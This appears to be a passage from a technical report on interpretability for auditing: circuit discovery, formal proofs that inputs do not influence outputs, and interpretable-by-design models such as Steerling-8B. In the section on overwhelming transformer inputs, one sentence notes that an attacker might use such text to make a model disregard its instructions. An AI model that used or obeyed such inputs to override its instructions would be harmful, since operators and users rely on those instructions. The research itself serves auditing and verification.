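A better method may not settle which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show why, using a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so its algorithm is already known. At each position, the model calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections supplies only each token's position in the text, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing that connection's value with the value from another input of the same length therefore changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the position information the model needs, so under that test the connection belongs in the circuit.

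Both results are correct, because the two experiments test different things. Copying in values from other inputs is the better test for an auditor who wants to know whether the connection carries any information about the text's content, but it cannot show that the model would work without the connection.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same difference in a trained language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because the values hardly changed between questions. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, with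 no sign that they carried information about a particular capital, although the zeroing result alone would suggest that they help to recall capitals.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, trace a circuit for one prompt at a time. The researchers first train a transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLP blocks whose features are easier to label than neurons. The graph records how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logits.

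The substitute is not exact. If an MLP block writes the vector m to the residual stream and the features account for only m̂, the difference is an error term:

e = m − m̂.

Adding the error term e back makes the total match the original model. Error terms appear in the graph as unexplained nodes, with arrows leading out but none leading in.

A path missing from the graph may still exist in the model. Suppose the graph shows no route from a feature for the customer's postcode to the answer. Changing that feature in the real model might change the MLP block's output in a way that the transcoder doesn't capture. That change would be in the error term e, which does have a route to the answer. The graph also keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt, so it omits any influence the postcode has by changing where the heads attend.

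Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That rate is useful for finding mechanisms to study, but it leaves most prompts without an adequate explanation.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Goodfire, an interpretability company, used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons connected with *The Lion King* in Qwen3-32B. Removing them made the model answer a riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz points out that this shows the group matters, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that no other group could have the same effect.

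Yavuz tested smaller models on questions that require two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country containing the Eiffel Tower?" He replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question about the country alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France") above the final one ("Paris"). Replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect.

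Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons he had selected. In 17 of the 28 cases, he found two groups with no neurons in common that could each reverse the preference alone. He identified these groups from the logits and did not check what text the model would generate with each. He also tested no subsets that included other neurons, so the models may contain more such groups.

Toy networks allow a more complete search for circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, each with over 500 possible interpretations on average. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations,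 perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so the toy results may overstate how many explanations they would have.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a study of GPT-2 small, suggests that the problem remains serious. It considers a company that uses a circuit to explain its model in the technical documents that the EU's AI Act requires. A second analyst with the same model and software ought to reach a compatible explanation. Mahale searched for the circuit behind the name task using thousands of combinations of settings from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where and how widely the model carries out the task.

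The two statements disagreed in 73% of pairs. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections. The circuits' behaviour also agreed little more than chance would predict, so they do not seem to be different descriptions of one mechanism.

Some of this disagreement occurs because the settings produce circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they were mainly in, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore find something real about the model, but not reliably enough for two auditors to expect the same answer. Mahale tested only one model on one task. Analysts who agreed on every setting in advance would disagree less, but they would still have to justify their choice of settings.

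### What such circuits are good for

Defenders of circuit research can accept all of this and still argue that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it lets people predict or control the model. In the XOR network, flipping v₁ always flips the output, so someone who knows only about v₁ can control the network, even though v₂ and v₄ form an equally good circuit.

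The best evidence that circuits help predict a model's behaviour comes from the sparse model that counts brackets, where OpenAI's researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. The evidence that circuits help repair models is weaker. Wang and colleagues list fixing errors among the reasons to study mechanisms, but their circuit explains a task that GPT-2 small already does well. In principle, a developer could use a circuit to decide which component to change, then test the edited model directly. The developer would have to check whether other components had restored the unwanted behaviour, but would not have to prove that the circuit was the only one.

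Circuits are particularly useful for disproving claims that an input never affects a model's output, because one counterexample is enough. If a bank claims that the postcode in a customer's letter never affects its model's decision, an auditor can disprove this with two letters that differ only in the postcode and lead to different decisions. Finding such a pair at random might take a very long time, but a circuit that appears to carry the postcode can suggest which letters to try. The pair disproves the claim even if the circuit is incomplete or is one of many that could explain the decision.

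The counterexample must involve real inputs. When Yavuz copied 12 neuron values from one question into another, he showed that changing those neurons can change the answer, but the model might never produce that combination of values on its own. The effect must also be larger than the computer's rounding error. Yavuz ran these models at low numerical precision, and repeating a measurement with a different batch size and without reusing stored values could change the result by up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model.

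## What can be proved about extracted circuits, and at what cost

Proving that an input does not influence an output is much harder than finding a counterexample. If a path connects the two, the proof has to use the trained weights and hold for every input value. Researchers have produced such proofs for small networks. Finding a circuit with this kind of proof takes thousands of times as long as an ordinary search, and the time rises quickly with the size of the network and the range of inputs.

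### From weights to a proof

Take a small network with inputs a and b, where b lies between −1 and 1:

n₁ = max(0, b)

n₂ = max(0, −b)

c = a + n₁ − n₂ − b

Three routes lead from b to c, so the wiring does not rule out an effect of b on c. The approach to a proof that needs the least computation is to find the range of each value and add up the ranges. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so n₁ − n₂ − b must lie between −2 and 2. This bound is correct but useless, because it allows b to change c by as much as 4. It is so loose because the calculation treats the three terms as if they varied independently.

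Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If b is positive or zero, then n₁ = b and n₂ = 0, so c = a + b − b = a. If b is negative, then n₁ = 0 and n₂ = −b, so c = a + b − b = a. In both cases c equals a, so b does not affect c.

Verification programs combine the two approaches. A neuron of the form max(0, x) is either on or off, and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function that a computer can check easily. But 24 neurons can have up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) combinations of states, and 100 neurons can have more than 10³⁰. The program therefore computes bounds that take little compute for a whole region of inputs and splits the region only where the bounds are too loose. Small regions are much easier to check because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout.

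Neural network verifiers check one network at a time, usually by determining whether any input in a region can produce a forbidden output. To verify that input b has no influence on the output, an auditor must compare two runs. The auditor would therefore join two copies of the network into one, give both the same value of input a but separate values of b, and use the verifier to determine whether their outputs can ever differ.

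### Pairing a circuit with its model

Hadad and colleagues use the same technique to compare a circuit with the model it came from. They define two properties, each with a tolerance δ. Let f be the full model's output and f_C the circuit's.

A circuit is **input-robust** if it stays close to the model on every input z in a region, with the rest of the network frozen at fixed values such as zero:

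|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

A circuit is **patching-robust** if its output on a given input x stays close to the model's even when the rest of the network takes its values from a run on any other input z in the region:

|f_C(x, with the rest as in a run on z) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

In both cases, the verifier receives the model and the circuit as one paired network, but the wiring is different:

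| | Input-robust | Patching-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the circuit | z | x, which stays fixed |
| Input to the full model | z | z |
| Components outside the circuit | Frozen at fixed values | Copied from the full model's run on z |
| What the circuit's output must match | The model's output on z | The model's output on x |

Patching robustness comes closest to the claim that the rest of the network does not matter, because it covers every set of values that the other components take together on inputs in the region. Input robustness shows only that the circuit works when those components hold one particular set of values, and a different set might break it. A triple network can check both properties at once.

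Patching robustness still leaves a gap because all the replacement values come from the same run. In the six-part XOR network, v₂ to v₆ cancel out in every run, so v₁ alone is perfectly patching-robust, even though removing only v₂ can change the answer.

Hadad and colleagues state a condition that would close this gap. The network's activations must be "closed under concatenation", meaning that values that components take in different runs could also occur together in a single run. If this holds, and the patching region includes the input region, a circuit that has both properties keeps them when components are added back. The XOR network violates the condition because v₂ and v₃ are always equal.

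Deep networks generally violate this condition too. If a component gets all its input from earlier components, their values determine its value, so it cannot combine freely with them unless it is constant. The condition is useful for stating what a proof would need, but few real networks will meet it exactly.

An auditor could instead test the circuit while letting every component outside it vary independently over all its possible values. In the XOR network, v₁ would then fail, because v₂ could be 1 while the others were 0. The auditor could leave out only v₆, which is always 0 and does not matter. Hadad and colleagues' experiments copy all the values from one run, so they do not establish that a circuit would pass this stronger test.

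### Fifty minutes for one circuit

Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks, one for each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (synthetic runway images for steering an aircraft on the ground). For each circuit, they took a batch of three images and ran two searches for components to remove. The ordinary search removed a component if the circuit still matched the model on those three images. The other search also required a proof that the circuit matched the model on every slightly altered version of them.

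These were the average results for input robustness:

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the network | 72 | 34 | 48 | 8 |
| Size of ordinary circuit | 16.5 | 12.6 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Size of proved circuit | 19.2 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary circuits that were robust | 46.5% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Proved circuits that were robust | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
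| Time for ordinary search | 0.23 s | 0.31 s | 0.11 s | 0.01 s |
| Time for proved search | 2,971 s | 612 s | 991 s | 180 s |

The proved circuits reach 100% by design, because the search removes a component only when the verifier can prove that the circuit still matches, so their sizes are more informative. On CIFAR-10, circuits that usually failed needed fewer than three extra filters on average to gain a guarantee. Finding each circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

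The guarantee covers only very small changes to the images, and it gets harder to prove as the changes grow. On MNIST, when Hadad and colleagues raised the largest allowed change to each input value from 0.005 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. At 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits was robust. A circuit that contains the whole network matches it trivially, so a proof for a circuit with about 29 of the 34 neurons excludes very little of the network.

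The patching results show this problem even more clearly. For CIFAR-10, the proved circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each. This rules out a substantial effect for only the remaining six or so filters, and only on three photographs. For those six, the proof shows only that replacing their values with those from slightly altered photographs changes the correct class's logit by at most 0.1. The input-robust circuits were much smaller partly because their tolerance was looser, at 2.0.

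The results on MNIST were better. The patching-robust circuits averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for circuits found by setting the other neurons to zero. Replacing a neuron's value with one from a slightly altered image probably changes it less than setting it to zero, so more neurons can safely be left out of the circuit. Only 58% of the circuits found using zeros and 56% of those found using average values were patching-robust.

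The published percentages leave out ordinary circuits whose robustness the verifier could not determine within its time limit, which was 45 seconds for most checks. These were at most 5% of the circuits for input robustness, but 31% for patching on CIFAR-10, even with a two-minute limit.

### Stable circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that sounds similar but concerns the search instead of the model. Circuit searches start from a set of examples, and swapping a few of them can change the result. Anani and colleagues run a search many times, deleting examples at random each time, and count how often each component appears. They certify a component as inside the circuit if it appears often enough, or outside if it appears rarely enough, and otherwise make no decision about it.

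Suppose they delete each example with probability 0.9, and a component appears in 95% of the resulting circuits. If someone then changes five examples, all five are missing from a random subset with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and in those cases the change makes no difference. The vote can therefore fall by at most 41 percentage points, to 54%, which is still a majority. In general, if a component's share of the vote is above τ and the deletion probability is p, the guarantee covers up to r changes, where

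r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Since the researchers estimate the votes from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

Anani and colleagues applied this to image classifiers and to GPT-2 small. In GPT-2, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. In an image classifier's circuit for crocodiles, certification kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped an unstable one that responds to birds. Certification would help with part of the disagreement Mahale found between analysts, because two analysts starting from slightly different examples would reach compatible circuits. They could still disagree if they used different search settings.

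However, "certified out" means only that the search reliably leaves a component out. The component may still affect the model. A search that always returned v₁ for the XOR network would be stable, so v₂ would be certified out even though removing it breaks the model.

### Proving that a transformer ignores word order

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, prove a no-influence claim about a language model without extracting a circuit. They fix a text and a final token, and leave a gap between them for other tokens. The fixed text "overwhelms" the model if the most likely next token stays the same whatever tokens fill the gap.

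Their proof compares two numbers. One is W, an upper bound on how much any logit can differ between two ways of filling the gap. The other is g, the difference between the two highest logits for any one filling. The top token cannot change if

W < g/2.

For example, suppose the two highest logits are 9 and 5, so g = 4, and W is 1.5. Then the top token's logit never falls below 7.5, and no other logit rises above 6.5.

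Finding W requires a limit on how much attention the free tokens can receive. Attention divides each token's exponentiated score by the total, so a long fixed text leaves less attention for the free tokens. If each of 450 fixed tokens has an exponentiated score of at least 1, and each of 30 free tokens has one of at most 2, the free tokens together receive at most 60/510 of the attention, or about 12%. The proof then bounds how far that share could move the logits.

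The general algorithm allows any tokens in the gap, but Stambler and colleagues tested a version that allows only reorderings of a given passage. They trained a one-layer transformer on news articles and filled the gap with a sentence or two from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. The fixed texts contained up to 500 tokens of random characters, news sentences or repetitions of the phrase "what is it".

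With fewer than about 180 fixed tokens, the bound hardly changed. It fell sharply at around 180 tokens and again at around 350, and the proof succeeded for some of the longer texts. The *Hamlet* passage has more than 10²⁰ possible orderings, too many to test individually. In some cases the guarantee also held as the model generated more tokens, but for news sentences and the longer passage it failed after a few.

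This proves functional no-influence in a trained transformer, but only for one fixed text at a time, and only for which token ranks first, not for the probabilities. Stambler and colleagues treat this kind of insensitivity largely as a fault. A model that ignores word order cannot tell whether a line of code uses a variable before defining it, and an attacker might use an overwhelming text to make a model disregard part of its instructions. But the same proof would be useful to a bank that wanted to show that the order of the paragraphs in a letter never affects a decision.

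Part of the difficulty comes from how the paper defines normalisation. Its formulas rescale each channel using its average and spread over the whole text, so changing one free token affects every position. Reordering the tokens leaves both quantities unchanged, which is why the restricted version gives much tighter bounds. A standard transformer normalises each position separately, which should make the general version easier in a one-layer model. Stambler and colleagues say that with more layers, their bounds become too loose to be useful.

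### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Understanding how a network works can greatly reduce the computation a proof needs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. This differs from proving no influence but runs into the same difficulties.

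There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and calculate the exact accuracy. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this method.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. They used this knowledge, together with the structure of attention, to write shorter proofs:

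| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and other parts | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof with 2²⁵ calculations works because attention takes an average. A list with two different smaller numbers therefore cannot pull the model's output further from the right answer than the worse of two lists that each contain only one of them. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shortest proofs cut the work further, but by a smaller factor, and lose far more accuracy. Although the models are the same, a few of these proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy of almost zero unless they use some careful tricks.

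Gross and colleagues call their method "pessimal ablation" because it gives the unexplained parts of a model their worst possible values instead of average or sampled ones. These worst-case assumptions weaken the proof less when the explanation is more faithful, and the proved accuracy was indeed higher for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation by how tight and short a proof it allows.

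The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together, and each matrix is close to a very simple one. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but then they would lose the computation saved by simplifying.

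*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to replace the handwritten proofs with an automatic method. It uses a crosscoder, which re-expresses a model's activations at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof moves through the model one layer at a time:

new error ≤ K × (previous error) + (error from this layer),

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The researchers applied the method to a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. For a single MLP layer the bound meant something, but for the whole model it was vacuous, meaning that it was too loose to rule out even very poor performance.

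Much of the error within an MLP layer arises because several features affect the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. This raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoders still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. In the second layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the explanation easier to turn into a proof, although the penalty changes the crosscoder and not the model.

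### Hard in principle, or only in practice

Better software would not remove all of these difficulties. Let φ be a logical formula with hundreds of true-or-false inputs, and suppose a network returns c = 1 when b = 1 and φ is true, and c = 0 otherwise. Then b influences c if and only if some setting of the other inputs makes φ true. A program that could quickly check every claim that one variable does not influence another could therefore also quickly determine whether any given formula can be made true. This problem, called Boolean satisfiability, is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

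Finding the smallest circuit is harder still, because the 72 filters of the CIFAR-10 network have about 4.7 × 10²¹ subsets, and each could require a hard verification check. Hadad and colleagues cite Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) among the results showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute. Accepting a weaker guarantee means the search needs far fewer checks. Removing filters one at a time takes 72 checks for one pass and up to 2,628 if the search repeats until no more can be removed. A binary search from Adolfi and colleagues needs only about seven, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one filter that can't be removed.

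A particular trained network may be easy to analyse even if the problem is hard in the worst case. The small network at the start of this section needed only two cases, and a developer can choose designs that avoid the hard instances. A more basic problem is that a claim of exactly no influence may be false for a dense model, in which case a verifier can at best prove a bound on the effect.

Other obstacles are engineering problems. Exact methods suit networks built from on-or-off neurons, but transformers also contain exponentials, products of activations and normalisation, which verifiers have to approximate more loosely. Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers now handle some image networks with millions of parameters and are improving quickly, though transformers remain a major challenge. Faster hardware and tighter approximations should help, but the proofs for language models described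 here cover only one layer, far fewer than frontier models have.

Better software may or may not solve the problem of compounding errors. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, there is no short proof for software to find. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. That might work for large models, but it would not guarantee that a given failure never happens.

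### What a developer could change

A designer can make such proofs easier without removing every path. The most direct way is to stop each layer from magnifying differences, so that errors at most add up rather than compound. Fixed normalisation and sparse weights would also help.

Missing paths make the claim easier to prove even when they do not settle it. If the diagram shows that every route from b to c passes through one small module, a verifier only has to prove that the module's output does not depend on b, however large the rest of the model is.

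The designer can also limit a module's output. Suppose the bank lets a language model read a customer's letter and adjust the credit score, but a final step limits the adjustment to between −5 and 5 points. If the letter affects the score only through this adjustment, changing the letter can move the score by at most 10 points. Proving this doesn't require verifying the language model, and the limit still holds after retraining.

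## What built-in structure costs in capability

Capping a language model's adjustment to a credit score at 5 points makes a proof easy, but it stops a letter from moving the score by 20 points even when the letter justifies it. Any restriction that helps with a proof rules out some potentially useful behaviour. Researchers have tried designs ranging from a complete diagram to a single readable layer on top of an ordinary transformer, and the reported losses in capability vary greatly.

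### Stories drawn entirely as diagrams

DisCoCirc models are structured throughout, with a wire for each person in a text and a box for each verb. In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) tested DisCoCirc on computer-generated stories modelled on bAbI, an older set of toy reading tests. In the stories, actors walk in a compass direction, turn, follow one another or go the opposite way to someone else. The larger of the two datasets uses nine verb phrases, and every question is whether two actors are going in the same direction.

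Suppose Alice walks north, Carol walks east, Bob walks south, Carol turns left, and Bob then follows Alice. The question is whether Alice and Bob are going the same way. The model discards Carol's wire, which never meets the other two and so cannot affect the answer. It then compares the story with two possible endings, "goes in the same direction as" and its negation, and chooses the better match.

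Each box in this version is a small quantum circuit. Duneau and colleagues trained the boxes by simulating them on ordinary computers, but they expect the computation needed to simulate large stories to grow exponentially, so they ran some of the larger stories on a quantum processor.

In the two-direction dataset, the training stories had up to 8 actors. Duneau and colleagues used stories with up to 20 actors to choose the version of the compositional model that generalised best, and kept those with 21 to 30 for the final test. The model's accuracy did not fall on stories larger than the training ones. On larger stories, GPT-4 did no better than guessing, and neither did the transformer and LSTM (an older recurrent design) that they trained for comparison.

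This is good evidence that the right structure can help a model generalise. Once the model has learned a box for "follows", it can reuse the box in a story of any length. But the comparison with GPT-4 was uneven, because a parser written for these stories gave DisCoCirc the correct wiring, while GPT-4 had to infer from the text who did what. A short program that tracked each actor's direction could also answer every question.

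The field has moved slowly since. *Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (July 2026) still calls this experiment the most recent hardware milestone. It also claims that contemporary language models lack the same advantage, but the only large language model it names is GPT-4, from 2023.

Even a complete diagram may exclude little when the story is dense. To build their densest stories, Duneau and colleagues start with an interaction between every pair of actors (435 for 30 actors), then cut the story to length. As interactions accumulate, most actors gain a path to most others, and fewer discards fall through. The experiments also cover only one kind of question, so they don't measure how much capability a general assistant would lose if it were given this structure.

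### One layer of named concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, keeps most of the transformer unchanged and adds a concept bottleneck just before the output. In a concept bottleneck, an idea from 2020, the model first estimates concepts that people understand and then bases its prediction on them. A bottleneck model for loans might estimate "stable income" and "heavy debts" and combine the two into a decision.

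Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gave Steerling-8B 33,732 named concepts and another 101,196 that have no preset meaning and develop during training. To obtain the names, they had a language model tag 44 million passages, merged the tags into a library of concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training text. In outline, the model looks like this:

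```
              next-token scores
                      |
                  [  add  ]
              |       |       |
           named   unnamed  remainder
          concepts concepts
              |       |       |
              +-------*-------+
                      |
          [ 32-layer transformer ]
              |       |       |
             every visible token
```

At each position, the layer splits the transformer's final vector h into three parts:

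h = k + u + ε.

Here k adds up the vectors of the named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1, u does the same for the unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so the logit of a token y with output weights W_y splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y.

If the logit of "goal" is 7, the concept "football" might contribute 4, the unnamed concepts 2 and the remainder 1. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at any position.

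### What the developer reports

The figures for Steerling-8B come from Guide Labs itself, but the company has released the models, so others can test them. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of the parameters. In the smallest test model it was 89%, because the library stayed the same size while the rest of the model shrank. Madsen and colleagues expect the share to fall below 1% at frontier scale.

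That forecast assumes a fixed library, yet they also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors as wide as the residual stream, one to detect it and one to write it. At Steerling-8B's width of 4,096, a million named concepts would need

2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000 ≈ 8.2 billion parameters,

about as many as the whole model has now. Compressing the vectors, as Guide Labs already does for the unnamed concepts, would reduce this a great deal.

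Madsen and colleagues measured the layer's effect on capability by training small models with and without it and fitting a curve to each group. In these curves, loss falls in proportion to C^−α, where C is training computation. For ordinary transformers, α was 0.060 without the layer and 0.070 with it. For diffusion models, such as Steerling-8B, α was 0.053 without the layer and 0.072 with it. They describe the reduction in capability as a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale.

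Taken literally, the curves imply that models with the layer catch up as computation increases, because their α is larger. The gap shrinks by about 2% of the loss for every tenfold increase in computation in ordinary transformers, and by about 4% in diffusion models. But Madsen and colleagues think α is larger mostly because the library is too big for the smallest models and worsens their results. If so, the gap will shrink more slowly as models grow.

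These paired comparisons also cover a narrower range of computation than the three orders of magnitude the paper claims. Their budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of them and has no counterpart trained without the layer. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models with the layer. The design therefore scales fairly predictably, but this result doesn't show how well an ordinary model would have done with the same training.

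Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much computation:

| | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven tests | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2 to 67.3 |
| After instruction training, six tests | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9 to 55.4 |

The base model scores about 11% below the average, which roughly fits the paper's claim of "within approximately 10%". After instruction training, the gap is 26%, although the two rows use different tests and slightly different competitors.

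Neither gap measures the effect of the concepts alone. Steerling-8B had less training, and its data contained little mathematics or code. It also learned by filling in hidden tokens, and Madsen and colleagues hid too many of them late in the main training run. As a result, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before a further stage of training repaired the damage. An ordinary model trained in the same way might have done no better.

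### What the layer guarantees

The layer's sums are exact, so if "football" contributes 4 to the logit of "goal", removing that contribution and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the logit by exactly 4, whichever other concepts are active. This guarantee is possible because it covers only the final addition. Attribution methods such as SHAP can't provide it for a whole network.

Editing k changes the total only if the remainder ε stays fixed, because the model defines ε as h − k − u. Suppose h is 10, made up of k = 6, u = 3 and ε = 1. If an auditor sets k to zero and keeps ε at 1, the total falls to 4. But if the software recalculates ε after the edit, ε becomes 7 and the total returns to 10, so the edit has no effect.

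The transformer below the layer is still dense, so any visible token can affect any concept. In a bank's model, the postcode on a letter could raise or lower "financial hardship", and the model's structure would not prevent it. Permanently switching off a concept called "postcodes" would stop that concept from affecting the output, but information about the postcode could still get through as "wealthy suburbs", as an unnamed concept or as part of the remainder.

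Steerling-8B provides only part of the guarantee that a causal mask does. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, and each position can attend to its whole block and all earlier blocks, so a later token can affect an earlier position in the same block. In training on conversations, an answer often ends partway through a block, so the start of the user's next message would have been visible while the model was learning to write the answer. Madsen and colleagues avoided this by splitting each conversation into several examples, each ending with one of the answers.

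The remainder ensures that the three parts always add up to h, so the finished layer passes on the transformer's vector unchanged. The layer describes the vector without restricting it, which probably explains much of why the loss in capability is small. Training does constrain the model somewhat, by randomly dropping part of the remainder so that the model learns to rely on the concepts.

Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder after trying a smaller test model without it. That model's loss was higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, was about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

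Madsen and colleagues report that about 88% of each prediction in the base model passes through the concepts, rising to 89% after instruction training. This measure sums the absolute values of the contributions and counts named and unnamed concepts together. For example, if the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed ones 8 and the remainder 1, the score is 90%, even though named concepts make up only 10% of the total.

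### Whether the labels are right

A variable's label can be misleading even when its contribution to the output is calculated exactly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Anyone who read the label would misunderstand what had influenced the output. Researchers call this concept leakage.

They reply that training can discourage it. For part of the training, they replace the model's own concept activations with ones from the labelled text, so that the rest of the model learns to use each concept in its intended sense. In a small test, when they kept doing this half the time, an AI judge rated the match between each concept's label and the words the concept promotes at about 3.7 out of 5. When they phased it out completely, the rating was about 2.6 but general ability was no different, so ordinary benchmarks would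 not have shown that the labels had become worse. The finished Steerling-8B scored 3.8.

They also penalise covariance between the named and unnamed parts, but covariance measures only linear relationships. Suppose a named activation is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1, and an unnamed one is 1 when the named one is 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is zero, even though the named activation completely determines the unnamed one. The penalty therefore reduces duplication but does not guarantee that the unnamed part lacks the named information. The measured overlap also rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training.

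The model's reported average error of 0.002 in detecting named concepts also looks better than it is, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage has ten labels, a detector that assigned every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.003.

Steering provides a more demanding test. If a concept's vector really means "football", adding it inside the network should make the model write about football. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts and had an AI judge score the results from 0 to 2:

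| | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before special training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after special training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it considerably reduced quality. Before the special training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. Many of the vectors evidently correspond to their labels, but the architecture alone did not ensure this. Madsen and colleagues also tested with people whether the names in the library make sense, but a variable with a sensible name can still carry something else as well.

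### Whether deeper structure costs more

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs of this kind up to late 2025. It describes side channels like Steerling-8B's remainder as a way to gain capability by letting the explanation match the computation less closely. A strict bottleneck has no such channel and often loses accuracy because it discards any information its list of concepts doesn't cover.

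Like Steerling-8B, Backpack language models (2023) have a readable final step. Each word has several fixed vectors for its different senses, and the model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights, so every word in the context can still affect the result. Gao and colleagues warn that fixed vectors may also be too rigid when word meanings combine in ways that a sum can't capture.

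Generalised additive models extend the structure to the whole computation. They give each input its own function and add up the results:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

An additive model sums a separate function of each input. Anyone can plot these functions, but the model can't represent inputs that change each other's effect. Suppose an additive model rates film reviews by adding up a score for each word. If "not" lowers the score of "not good" below that of "good", it must also lower the score of "not bad" below that of "bad" by the same amount. Adding a function for every pair of inputs fixes this example, but 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs, and some meanings depend on three or more words.

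Kolmogorov–Arnold networks avoid that limit by stacking layers in which every connection is a curve that people can plot. According to the survey, these networks are often slow and unstable to train, and perform worse than standard networks as they grow. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which also restrict nearly every part of the model, take far more compute to train than dense ones.

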